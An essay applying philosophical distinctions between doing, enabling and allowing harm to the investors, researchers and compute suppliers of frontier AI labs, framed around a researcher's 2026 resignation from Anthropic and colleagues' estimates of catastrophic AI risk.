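# Doing, enabling or allowing harm: the ethics of funding, staffing and supplying frontier AI developers

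## The question and the distinctions it rests on

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their contributors are the investors who give them money, the researchers and engineers who give them labour, and the firms that provide their compute, meaning the chips, data centres and cloud services on which AI models train and run. Some of the people who build these models think that later ones could kill everyone. If that danger is real, contributors have some connection with it, and the kind of connection matters ethically. A person can do harm, enable harm that someone or something else directly causes, or merely allow harm that she could have prevented. Most people hold that doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, so whether contributors do, enable or allow harm affects how strict their duties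 are and what could excuse them for continuing to contribute.

Jacob Coxon stopped contributing in September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, researching pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a very large body of data. On 8 September he wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risk but raced anyway, on the theory that no rival would be as careful. In an interview for Axios'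 *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually lead to cut corners. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

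Colleagues who shared much of his concern stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what their makers intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one (The Next Web, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The fuller text of his post makes clear that he was not speaking of present models (Fox 11 Los Angeles, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, agreed in a personal capacity and added that more senior employees were more concerned, according to Nolan's report.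 A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up*, 2026).

Insiders say their own work is dangerous, but that does not prove it is. Hubinger gave a personal estimate of the chance of an unprecedented event, and The Next Web pointed out that plenty of serious researchers put the figure far lower, some at effectively zero. Machine-learning researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2022 typically gave a 5 percent chance to extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports other estimates that run to 20 percent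 and sometimes far higher. The moral question about contributors arises only if the risk is substantial. Someone who thinks it negligible has no reason to ask whether a pretraining researcher would be doing harm or merely enabling it. The question is therefore what contributors owe to everyone else if the insiders are roughly right.

Coxon and Hubinger agree about the risk to a surprising degree but acted differently on it. One could treat this as a disagreement about results. Perhaps Hubinger's presence makes a catastrophe less likely, and perhaps Coxon's absence changes nothing because the lab will hire someone else. For a consequentialist, who judges conduct only by its outcomes, nothing else matters. Most other moral theorists think that even if we knew the outcomes, we would still have to settle what each man is doing to the people whose lives are at stake.

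### Doing and allowing harm

Philosophers usually study the difference between doing and allowing harm through very bare examples, so that nothing else affects the judgement. One family of examples, which goes back to Jonathan Bennett, involves a cart and a hill. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, discusses the versions that the philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland used in a book on global poverty:

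- Push: a cart stands at the top of a hill. Sue gives it a push, and it rolls down and injures Bill, who is sitting at the bottom.
- Stay Back: the cart is already rolling. Sue could put a rock in its way and stop it, but she does not, and it injures Bill.
- Remove: the cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it. Sue takes the rock away, and the cart goes on down the hill and injures Bill.

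In Push, Sue does harm, because an unbroken sequence of events runs from her shove, through the moving cart, to Bill's injury. Barry and Øverland say they know of nobody who would deny that she harms him. Philosophers also agree that in Stay Back she allows harm, because the sequence that ends in the injury began without her and she is connected to it by something she failed to do.

Philosophers disagree about Remove. Sue acts, as in Push, but she never touches the cart, and the danger to Bill existed before she came along, as in Stay Back. Some philosophers count this as doing harm, some as allowing harm, and Barry and Øverland put it in its own category. Ordinary people disagree too. They are much more likely to say that Sue does harm in Remove if she knew how badly Bill would suffer and could easily have left the rock alone, but such facts don't affect how they classify Push.

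A member of the public who has never been involved with AI, and who does nothing to restrain the labs, is in roughly the same position as Sue in Stay Back. Coxon has been in that position since he resigned, at least as far as future models go. Hubinger, Anthropic's investors and the firms that supply its compute are not, because each helps a lab to operate. But it is far from obvious that what any of them does is comparable to pushing a cart at someone.

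### How strict a duty is

A negative duty is a duty not to harm others, and a duty to aid is a duty to help or protect them. Sue breaks a negative duty in Push, while any duty she breaks in Stay Back is a duty to aid. Philippa Foot, whose essays shaped much of the later debate, linked negative duties with a right against interference, and duties to aid with a right to goods or services from others. She thought interfering with someone typically requires more justification than withholding help.

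The strength of a duty is usually called its stringency, which is measured by how much cost to oneself, or how much good to others, it takes to justify acting against it. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland illustrate this in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* with broken arms. Suppose that a woman's arm will break unless she breaks a stranger's. She may not do it, even though refraining costs her as much as she would have inflicted. Nor may she break the stranger's arm to save the arms of two other people, even though one broken arm is a better result than two. Suppose instead that the stranger's arm is about to break anyway, and that she could prevent this only by letting her own arm, or the arms of two other people, break. Letting the stranger's arm break is now much easier to defend. The stranger's injury and the competing costs and benefits are the same in all of these cases, but whether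 she may cite those costs and benefits to justify herself differs. A stringent duty limits appeals both to one's own costs and to the good one will bring about.

Contributors to AI labs have reason to want both excuses. A researcher who stays because leaving would mean giving up valuable shares is citing a personal cost (Coxon gave up his). Another may stay because a lab with careful people in it is safer than one without them, which is an appeal to good results and the usual argument for working at a lab. Either excuse might be enough if such work merely allows harm, but if it does harm, the cost or benefit would have to be much larger, and a benefit that only slightly exceeds the harm would not be enough.

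A strict duty need not be absolute. Warren Quinn, another central figure in this debate, held that the right against being harmed is much harder to override than the right to aid, which leaves open that it could be overridden. Giving aid can also be a duty, not just an act of generosity. *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (Barry 2019) counts both the duty to save a drowning stranger and the duty not to break the stranger's arm as stringent moral reasons, and adds that culpable failure to assist can be a very serious offence.

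This last point answers a well-known objection. In 1975 James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones arrives intending to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones's behaviour no better than Smith's, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, in the 2025 revision by Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, illustrates one reply, Quinn's, with an example about privacy. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter a home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. How much justification an act needs is therefore a separate matter from how bad it is when unjustified. Jones's duty to save the boy was easier to outweigh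 than Smith's duty not to kill him, but this didn't help Jones, because he had no justification at all. An investor who merely allowed a catastrophe for a trivial gain would be in the same position. Classifying a contributor as allowing harm means that more justifications are open to her, but she still needs to have one.

Stringency also concerns what people owe after they have acted against a responsibility. Barry calls a responsibility constraining when the burden of meeting it, or the good that could come from breaching it, does not easily justify a breach. He calls it demanding when someone who has breached it must bear large burdens to repair the effects. Someone who breaks another person's arm owes substantial compensation, while someone who let it break owes much less, perhaps nothing. Human extinction would leave nobody to compensate, but a past contributor may still be able to act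 against the harm before it happens. In Jason Hanna's example, a poisoner puts a lethal dose in a teapot in the morning and can still warn the victim before he drinks in the afternoon. According to Hanna, she must warn him even if she could use the time to save five other people from drowning, whereas a rescuer with no such past should save the five. But she may not drive over an unconscious person who blocks the road to the teapot, even if five people are about to drink from it. Her duty seems stricter than an ordinary duty to aid and less strict than a duty not to kill. If three years of pretraining research did contribute to a future harm, resigning did not undo the contribution, and a public warning looks like an attempt to meet this intermediate kind of duty.

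### What the distinction is not

The distinction between doing and allowing harm does not line up neatly with the distinction between acting and omitting to act. Foot's example was an actor who fails to turn up for a performance. He spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to fail, even though he has not done anything in the ordinary sense. Bennett described a benefactor who telephones to cancel a regular payment that has been keeping a child from starvation. The call is an action, yet many would say that the benefactor lets the child die. Philosophers still argue about both examples, but the examples are enough to show that an investor's signature on a transfer does not by itself settle whether the investor does harm or allows it. The same question remains open for a compute supplier whose contract renewed automatically this year without any action on its part.

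Whether someone does or allows harm is also separate from whether they intend it. A driver who runs over a pedestrian without noticing has killed her, and a man who watches a child drown so that he can inherit the child's fortune has intentionally allowed a death. Woollard says of Push that Sue harms Bill whether or not she intended the harm, foresaw it or should have foreseen it. People who fund or work for a frontier lab need not want a catastrophe. Their innocent aims may affect how much blame they deserve, but don't settle whether they do harm. Hubinger's published estimate bears on foresight, because it shows that he has considered the possibility of catastrophe. Since September 2026, investors who read the news cannot easily claim to be unaware of that possibility either.

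People also confuse the distinction between doing and allowing harm with how hard a harm is to avoid. It is usually easier to avoid killing someone than to save someone, but not always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a driver whose light vehicle has lost its brakes, and who must cling to a tree to keep it from running into a pedestrian. If he lets go, he kills her, however hard it was to hold on. Likewise, the sacrifice involved in leaving a well-paid job does not turn doing harm into allowing it. It bears on the later question of whether the harm has an excuse.

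Probability matters more here than anything else on the list, because the harm may never happen. People sometimes use "make" for making something certain and "allow" for only making it possible, as when they say that God did not make a murder happen but allowed it. That distinction may well matter morally, but it is different from the one between Push and Stay Back. Someone who puts small doses of poison in another person's meals, with a 20 percent chance that the victim survives, has killed the victim if he dies. If only one person can water a plant and she doesn't, she guarantees its death without doing anything to it. So a 10 percent chance of extinction does not by itself show that the people who help to produce that risk are only allowing it. It is a further and harder question how strict the duty not to harm remains when the chance of harm is small.

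### Two senses of "enabling"

In Remove, someone enables harm by taking away a barrier that was holding back an existing threat. This is enabling in the narrow sense, which is how Foot used the word. Most philosophical writing on enabling concerns such cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls "safety net" cases. Examples include pulling a net from under a person who has jumped from a burning building and unplugging a respirator.

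In the wide sense, enabling harm also includes supplying means, which is giving another agent resources that it then uses in a way that causes harm. Barry's example is a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorise its own people. He counts the sale as a contribution to the harm, not a failure to prevent it, and thinks that knowingly providing others with the means of doing harm is a particularly problematic way to contribute. Ordinary speech covers both senses. Barry and colleagues report that psychologists who study the word have noticed that "enable" sometimes means roughly "help" and sometimes "make possible". They also describe experiments in which Wolff showed people simulations of a boat in a shallow pool with a bank of fans. As Wolff predicted, people said the fans "enabled" the boat to reach a spot when it already tended that way and the fans pushed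 it along, and "caused" it to get there when it had no such tendency. In this description of enabling, the fans add force to something already under way rather than remove an obstacle, as a new round of investment does for a lab that intends to build more powerful models anyway.

The two senses differ in ways that ought to affect the moral verdict. In Remove, the cart is already on its way to Bill, and Sue only takes away a rock. An arms dealer adds the weapons, and without weapons from somewhere there might be no threat on that scale, so the sale looks worse than what Sue does. But the regime, unlike the cart, chooses to fire on its own people, and that choice stands between the dealer and the deaths. This makes the sale look better, or at least shifts some of the responsibility. Much of the argument about barriers also depends on whose barrier it was. If someone is sheltering from a boulder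 behind a car, driving the car away is different when it is the driver's own than when it belongs to the person sheltering. This question has no obvious counterpart when someone transfers money to a lab.

Some conduct in the AI industry fits the narrow sense. An employee who switched off a monitoring system, or approved a model's release without the required checks, would be like someone taking a rock out of the cart's way. In his Axios interview, Coxon said he feared that companies under pressure would "skip steps in the oversight process". But contributors mostly give a lab money, research or computing power, which are means. Philosophers' conclusions about Remove apply to providing means only with further argument.

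## Tests that recognise only doing and allowing

Many philosophers think that someone who could have prevented a harm either did it or merely allowed it. On their view, Remove, in which Sue takes away the rock that would have stopped the cart, must be a case of one or the other. The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, a name that Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, traces to Warren Quinn, holds that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. On this doctrine, if Sue does harm in Remove, her duty is as strict as in Push, but if she merely allows it, she breaks at most a duty to aid. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, points out that a defender of the doctrine must both say what the distinction is and show that it matters morally. A test that succeeds at one of these tasks may still fail at the other.

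### Foot's four relations to a harmful sequence

When someone dies, we usually pick out one series of events as what killed them, as a coroner does in a verdict. Philippa Foot's test asks how the agent is related to that series. She distinguished four relations:

- Initiating: the agent sets the harmful sequence going.
- Sustaining: the agent keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped.
- Enabling: the agent removes an obstacle that would have stopped it.
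- Forbearing to prevent: the sequence is under way, and the agent could stop it but doesn't.

On Foot's test, someone who initiates or sustains a sequence does harm, while someone who enables it or forbears to prevent it allows harm. Foot's earliest papers seem to count only initiating as doing harm. She later added sustaining, reasoning that a person who keeps a sequence going starts a new stage of it. Sue initiates the sequence in Push and forbears to prevent it in Stay Back. In Remove she enables it, so on this test she allows Bill's injury.

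Foot grouped enabling with forbearing, even though Sue has to do something in Remove, because she thought the important contrast was between "a sequence that we originate or one that we allow to continue". Sue does not start the cart's descent, whether she picks up a rock or leaves one lying. Foot also had a moral reason for the grouping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she took interference to mean breaking into an existing sequence and starting a new one. Someone who merely enables a harm starts no new sequence, so she cannot violate the victim's right against interference, and at most violates his weaker right to aid. Any reason that would justify Sue in Stay Back, such as needing the time to save two other people, should therefore justify her in Remove as well.

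Quinn objected that Foot's test gives the wrong answer if allowing harm requires a threat that is already under way. In his example, a man usually fires up his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man surely lets his neighbour die and does not kill him, yet it sounds wrong to say that the neighbour was already in danger before the man left. Samuel Rickless replied that there was a threat all along, in the worsening weather and the neighbour's vulnerability to cold. Woollard thinks it better to stop asking whether the threat or the agent's behaviour came first. Suppose that a driver passes a man stuck on a hillside, knowing that a boulder will crush him. The driver allows his death whether the boulder is already rolling or starts to roll several hours later.

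Woollard takes the test to be whether the sequence is "appropriately independent" of the agent's behaviour. This cannot mean causally independent, because in cases of both doing and allowing, the harm usually would not have happened if the agent had behaved differently. In *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, Woollard therefore restates the test so that an agent brings about an outcome only if her behaviour is part of the sequence leading to it. Woollard calls Foot's account promising but incomplete, because Foot never explained what makes something part of a sequence. The omission is serious for anyone who keeps a frontier lab going with money or work. Foot would say that such a person does harm if she sustains a harmful sequence and allows harm if she enables one, but Foot gives little help in distinguishing sustaining from enabling.

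### Quinn and Bennett

*Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn 1989) looks at the agent's own conduct rather than the sequence. It picks out the part of that conduct which contributed most directly to the harm, and asks whether this was an action or an inaction. One contribution is less direct than another if it helps to explain the harm only by explaining the other. Suppose a mountain rescuer is driving two badly injured men to hospital and drives past a third man, Charlie, who lies helpless in the path of a boulder. Driving is an action, but it contributes to Charlie's death only by explaining why the rescuer did not free him. The most direct contribution is therefore the failure to free him, and the rescuer allows Charlie to die. If instead the boulder blocks the road and the rescuer pushes it towards Charlie to get past, the push is the most direct contribution and the rescuer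 does harm.

In Remove, Sue's most direct contribution is to take away the rock. That is an action, so on Quinn's test she does harm, and saving two other people would not justify it. Foot's answer is the opposite. Quinn seems to have thought his test too harsh for some cases of withdrawing help, because he suggested that his account might need "special amendments" for them. He never said what these were.

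Quinn added one complication, about objects that act on an agent's behalf. Suppose you are on a train, on your way to save some drowning people, and you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to reach the drowning people. Quinn says that you kill the person on the track, because the train is taking you where you want to go. If you had let it run for some other reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, you would not have killed that person. So what an agent wants can sometimes affect whether Quinn counts them as doing harm, even though intention and doing harm are supposed to be separate matters.

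Jonathan Bennett complained that Quinn takes the difference between actions and inactions for granted, without explaining why failing to help is not an action, or why pushing the boulder is not just a failure to leave it where it is. Bennett tried to avoid these terms in his own test, which is based on all the ways the agent could have moved at the time. If most of those movements would not have led to the harm, her relevance to it is positive, which corresponds roughly to doing. If most of them would have, her relevance is negative, which corresponds roughly to allowing. Someone who pours salt on a slug is positively relevant to its death, because almost anything else she might have done would have spared it. If she fails to move a slug out of the path of a car, her relevance is negative, because the slug would still have died if she had moved in almost any other way.

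Nearly every way Sue could have moved in Remove would have left the rock in place, so Bennett agrees with Quinn that Remove belongs with Push. A second test, which Bennett took from Alan Donagan, is whether the harm would still have happened if the agent had temporarily lost the power to act. It gives the same result, because the rock would have stopped the cart if Sue had fainted. Bennett thought that both tests influence our judgements and that we are most confident when their results match. But their results match for Remove, which divides both philosophers and ordinary people, so something other than these two tests must be affecting what people say.

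The counting test also has trouble with people who keep still. Suppose that dust will settle on a circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill, unless Henry moves. Any movement will do. Most of the things Henry could do would save Bill, so on Bennett's count Henry is positively relevant to the death if he sits still, although he seems merely to allow it. Now suppose that any movement will trip a motion detector and set off the explosion. Bennett's count makes Henry's relevance negative if he waves an arm, although he seems to kill Bill. Quinn added that Henry may sit still in the dust case if that is the only way to save five other people, but may not wave his arm in the detector case to save five. Bennett replied that a person can kill by keeping still, for example if he finds himself sitting on someone's chest and stays there until she suffocates. He also thought that cases like Henry's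 are so contrived that we fall back on a rule of thumb, that rest is allowing and motion is doing. The chest example shows that the rule has exceptions, but it doesn't show that Henry's dust case is one of them. (The count also goes wrong when a second killer stands ready to replace the first, since the victim then dies whatever the first one does.)

Bennett agreed with Quinn about which side Remove falls on, but he thought it obvious that the number of alternatives has no moral importance in itself. To him, what mattered was how hard the harm was to avoid. Harms that only a few movements would bring about are generally easy to avoid, which is why, on his view, we tend to think killing worse than letting die. When the two are equally hard to avoid, and all else is equal, they don't differ morally. So for Bennett, Sue's duty to leave the rock alone is strict only so far as leaving it alone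 is easy for her. Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, thinks Bennett dismissed the distinction's moral importance too quickly. Requiring people to move their bodies in one specific way restricts their freedom far more than requiring them to avoid a few movements, so even Bennett's own distinction might have some moral importance.

### Whose barrier it was

Foot classifies every removal of a barrier one way, and Quinn and Bennett classify every removal the opposite way. Jeff McMahan argued that removals can't all be classified alike. In his best-known pair of cases, someone leaps from a burning building and a firefighter places a self-standing net below. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, McMahan says, the enemy kills the jumper. But if the firefighter moves the net to catch two people jumping from another building, he only lets the first jumper die.

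On McMahan's test, removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and it either needs more help from her to stay in place or has not yet begun to work. This handles another of his cases well. An accountant misunderstands your instructions and is about to sign away 10 percent of your income to save the lives of people in a remote village, and you telephone to stop him. Surely you let the villagers die rather than kill them. Sue did not provide the rock in Remove, so on McMahan's test she does harm.

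Woollard accepts that removals differ but thinks McMahan misidentified the reason. In Woollard's view, the difference depends on whose resources the barrier consists of. *If This Is My Body* (Woollard 2013) changes the village case so that the money sits in an account whose interest has fed the villagers every month for over a year. The aid is working and needs no further effort from anyone. Yet you still merely allow the villagers to go hungry if you withdraw your own money, whereas you do them harm if you withdraw theirs.

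Woollard's main examples are a pair of cases called Drive-Away. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob has been bitten by a poisonous snake and will die unless he gets to hospital. The only car is in the boulder's path, where it would shield Victor, and Bob drives it away. Bob and the boulder move in the same way in both cases, but Woollard says that Bob allows harm to Victor if the car is Bob's and does harm if it is Victor's.

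Woollard's test explains this by distinguishing facts that can form part of a harmful sequence from facts that are only background conditions. Facts that can form part of a sequence are called substantial, and most of them are positive, such as the fact that a boulder is rolling down a hill. The fact that there is no wall in its way is negative and normally a mere condition. The test has four steps:

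1. Find a fact about the agent's behaviour that is relevant to the harm. Here it is that Bob drove the car away.
2. Ask whether this fact matters only because of some other fact. It does. Bob's driving matters only because it leaves no car in the boulder's path, and if the boulder had been too big for a car to stop, his driving would have made no difference to Victor.
3. Ask whether that other fact is substantial. The absence of a car is a negative fact, so normally it is a background condition. The chain from Bob to the harm is broken, and he merely allows it.
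4. Check for an exception. If the missing barrier belonged to the victim, its absence counts as substantial with respect to the harm he suffers. The chain is then unbroken, and Bob does harm.

The exception is narrow. If plants grow where Victor's car used to stand, the car's absence is only a background condition of their growth. "Belonging" is broader than legal ownership, since a car Victor had rented or borrowed from a neutral third party would also count as his.

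Woollard argues that whether someone does or allows harm can depend on who owns what. One might object that this should be a plain matter of fact, but Woollard replies that there are too many such cases to dismiss. In one of McMahan's, a man seizes a wealthy stranger's wallet to pay for an operation without which he will be disfigured, and the owner chases him and gets it back. The owner allows the disfigurement, and it is hard to explain why this counts as allowing without saying whose wallet it was. But people who disagree about who is entitled to what will also disagree about who is doing harm, and they cannot use the test to settle the dispute. Woollard applies the point to rich countries that negotiate unfavourable trade agreements with poor ones. Where such an agreement removes a barrier to poverty, negotiating it looks much more like doing harm if the poor were entitled to that barrier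 than if the rich were.

Woollard's theory deals best with cars and nets, but it is least clear about Remove, the case that began the dispute. If the rock was Bill's, Sue does harm, and if it was hers, she allows it. But the case is usually told as though the rock belonged to nobody, and Woollard's formulations then seem to give different answers. *If This Is My Body* treats a missing barrier as background unless some special feature makes it more than that. A stray rock has no obvious special feature, so Sue allows the injury. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* roughly defines a sequence as independent of an agent when every link between the two runs through a negative fact about the agent's own behaviour or resources. The stray rock was never Sue's resource, so by this definition she does harm.

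Woollard's answers about strictness follow from whether the agent does or allows harm, with one refinement. Bob may drive his own car away to save his life, even though Victor will die, but he may not take Victor's. Taking his own car away is still harder to justify than never having put it there, because Woollard thinks the difference between acting and not acting also has some weight. Suppose you pull your own net from under a falling man because the fire might damage its expensive frame. Many people would call that murder, though they wouldn't say so if you had merely refused to put the net there. Strictness can therefore come in degrees even if there are only two categories. Woollard also sets aside cases in which the sequence leading to harm runs wholly through another person's independent will. In such cases, we typically don't say that the agent did or allowed the harm. This exclusion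 may apply to a lab's contributors, because the lab's decisions stand between them and any catastrophe.

### Whether enabling is as easy to justify as allowing

Philosophers who classify Remove the same way can still disagree about how strict Sue's duty is. Rickless (2011) therefore addresses strictness directly in *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm*. Using "enabling" in the narrow sense, he defends what he calls the Equivalence Hypothesis, that enabling harm is morally equivalent to allowing it. He counts Foot and Matthew Hanser as allies. Hanser gives removals of barriers a category of their own, "preventing people from being saved", but holds that they are morally on a par with allowing harm when other things are equal. McMahan disagrees with the hypothesis, as do Kadri Vihvelin and Terrance Tomkow. They hold that many cases of enabling harm are morally indistinguishable from doing harm.

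Rickless's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents it, begins from cases in which enabling seems clearly permissible. In one, a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die without it. She disconnects the first patient to save them. This seems no worse than choosing to save the five in the first place. If it were as hard to justify as killing, it would be wrong, just as it would be wrong to push him under a car to save five people.

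Rickless has two replies to cases in which removing a barrier looks like killing. The first is that malice distorts our judgement. We call the enemy who takes the net a killer because he wants the jumper dead. If a passer-by with no ill will moves the same net to save five people, Rickless thinks that the passer-by merely allows the jumper to die. The second reply is that some apparent cases of enabling are really cases of initiating. In one such case, an innocent man stands on a gallows with a noose round his neck, and someone pulls the lever that opens the trapdoor. The trapdoor is a barrier of sorts, but according to Rickless no threatening sequence existed before the lever moved, so whoever pulls it starts one. If every counterexample involves either malice or a new sequence, the Equivalence Hypothesis survives.

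The reply about malice is plausible. Fiery Cushman and colleagues reported experiments in which people's moral judgements affected whether they classified conduct as doing or allowing. Richard Trammell made a similar point about Rachels's drowned cousin, arguing that being unable to tell two wines apart when both contain green persimmon juice doesn't show that they are the same wine. Trammell was defending the doctrine, but his point also helps Rickless, because a strong enough feeling about the enemy could hide what we think about the net.

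Rickless's reply to the gallows case is weaker. In the furnace case he found an existing threat, since an old man was vulnerable to the cold and the weather was getting worse. It is not clear why a man standing over a drop with a noose round his neck is under less of a threat. Guns create a similar difficulty. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that in many guns the trigger fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier, and nobody would say that shooting someone is morally like letting him die. Rickless could again say that there was no threat until someone pulled the trigger. But then much of his argument depends on when a threat begins, which Quinn's furnace story shows is hard to say.

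Woollard has a counterexample that neither reply answers. A man's wife is trapped at the top of a burning building, and he needs a net to save her. The only net available lies under a stranger who has jumped from another building. If the net belongs to the husband, he merely refuses to let the stranger use it, and he may take it, but he may not take it if it belongs to the stranger. His motive is love in both cases, so malice cannot explain the difference, and the stranger is already falling, so the husband does not start the sequence. Most people would let him save his wife rather than a stranger if he could help only one, so if taking the stranger's net were equivalent to allowing the stranger to die, the husband should be free to take it.

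A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the wrong lies in stealing the net. Hanser allows for something like this, since he thinks that preventing someone from being saved is worse than merely allowing harm when the resources the victim needs do not belong to the agent. But theft alone seems too small a wrong. If the stranger's net were lying unused in his garage, the husband could surely take it without asking in order to save Violet. Taking it is so hard to justify here because the stranger has provided it for his own protection and is about to need it. That looks much closer to harming him than to declining to help. The counterexample doesn't affect Rickless's view of cases where the barrier belongs to the person who removes it, but it does make it hard to hold that enabling as such is only as serious as allowing.

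Kai Draper proposes that need matters as well as ownership. If someone is sheltering from gunfire behind your car and you drive off to save your own life, Draper holds that your right to the car and your need for it together outweigh her need, so you do not unjustly harm her. If you drive off to protect the paintwork, her need outweighs your right, and you unjustly harm her. Woollard agrees that the two cases differ morally, but would say that you allow harm in both and have a good enough reason only when you are saving your life. This keeps the classification separate from the justification, which is useful for working out how strong a contributor's reasons must be before deciding whether the contributor has them.

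### Why the distinction might matter

None of these tests explains why doing harm should be harder to justify than allowing it. Woollard thinks Foot's appeal to rights against interference is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why those rights are stronger than rights to aid.

Quinn tried to give a deeper reason. If rights to be saved took priority over rights against harm, he argued, we ought to kill two people when that would save one. But the two would then be in danger themselves, and their combined rights to be saved would outweigh the one person's, so the priority undermines itself. Alan Strudler and David Wasserman have criticised this part of the argument. If the two kinds of right were equally strong, whether others may destroy a person's body would depend only on whether they would gain more than he would lose. The wishes of someone lying helpless on the road, for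 example, would never decide whether he could be killed. Quinn wrote that his body "seems rather to belong to the human community".

Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this shows at most that some rights must take priority, not that these particular rights should. We could instead give rights concerning the upper half of the body priority over rights concerning the lower half. That rule would be arbitrary, but it too would give each person a say that other people's needs do not always override.

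Woollard's answer relies on Frances Kamm's idea of imposition. A driver who hits a pedestrian imposes on her. If morality required him to wreck his car against a tree to save her from something else, her need would impose on him. Something belongs to a person only if it is protected against both kinds of imposition. A car is not really mine if others may take it apart whenever they need the parts, or if I must hand it over whenever someone else could put it to better use. Likewise, for my body to be mine, others must generally be forbidden to harm it, and I must generally be free not to use it for their benefit. These two conditions make up the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. Howard-Snyder's alternative would not provide both protections, because a rule about the upper and lower halves of the body has nothing to do with who is intruding on whom.

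This protection is not absolute. I may have to drive a heart-attack victim to hospital even if the trip seriously damages my car, and other people may talk near me even though their voices make my eardrums vibrate. But Woollard insists that it must hold in emergencies, because authority that disappears whenever something important is at stake is authority in name only. The argument is strongest for bodies, and it is less obvious that a person's claim to a car or a net has the same standing. Yet that claim decides the Drive-Away cases.

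Other defences of the distinction do not rely on ownership. Samuel Scheffler argues that anyone who holds herself to moral requirements already treats regulating her own conduct as a special responsibility, and that regulating one's conduct is something one does, not something one lets happen. If he is right, treating each other as responsible at all involves some distinction of this sort. But he doesn't analyse the distinction, so we cannot use his argument to classify Remove. Woollard's *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement* defends the distinction indirectly, by appeal to the limits of attention. Nobody can think about every harmful consequence of what she does, so morality can only require us to respond to harms with some feature that makes them easy to notice. A defence of this kind would give little support to a researcher or investor who has already noticed the harm, thought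 about it at length and estimated its probability.

### Whether it matters to the victim

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a different objection in *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, starting from the person who gets hurt. Maria is driving to hospital and will die if she arrives late. In one case she passes Wilfred, who is hurt and will die unless she stops. In another, Wilfred is healthy but stuck in the middle of a narrow bridge, and she can reach the hospital only by driving over him. Most people think she may drive past him but not over him. Now suppose she sees Wilfred from far off and can't tell which case she is in. If the doctrine of doing and allowing is true, whether she may drive on and save her own life depends on which case it is.

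But nothing that Wilfred cares about depends on whether he is killed or left to die. He wants to live, to be with his family and to go on enjoying what he loves, and he loses all of this either way. He would give up nothing to be crushed by an avalanche that a bystander failed to stop rather than one that a bystander caused. A friend who spent money to ensure this would do him no favour, and would do better to give the money to his children. If being killed is no worse for Wilfred than being left to die, why must Maria give up her life to avoid killing him?

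Carlsmith considers several answers. Wilfred might care about not being wronged, but this presupposes that killing him wrongs him in a way that leaving him does not, which is what the doctrine's defenders have to show. The difference might instead matter to Maria, but the reason she may not drive over Wilfred ought to have something to do with Wilfred. Or Wilfred might just have a stronger right against being killed, with no further explanation. Carlsmith finds this last view alienating, because rights would then be rules that bind people without being based on anything they have reason to care about. He objects only to the claim that the distinction matters in itself, which leaves room for practical justifications that appeal to the benefits of living by such rules. He also concedes that a theory of basic rights may well fit our considered intuitions better than any other.

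Woollard's account of belonging supplies the best reply. Even if Wilfred has no preference between two ways of dying, he may have reason to care whether his body is his own or whether other people may use it up whenever they have enough to gain. This concerns his standing throughout his life, including when nobody needs to cross a bridge. The reply isn't circular, because one can want authority over one's own body without first believing that killing is worse than letting die. Woollard then argues that this authority requires the doctrine. The reply also deals with a puzzle that Carlsmith raises. He imagines a bargain in which Maria gains permission to save herself and in return accepts a ban on killing Wilfred, and asks why the permission and the ban should come together. On Woollard's view, they do because each person's body belongs to them, so Maria need not give up her body for Wilfred's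 sake and may not destroy his to save herself.

Coxon's charge that the labs are "gambling with our lives" can be read as a complaint of this sort. It is partly about the size of the risk and partly about a few companies taking that risk with other people's lives. If Woollard is right, the second part matters independently of the first.

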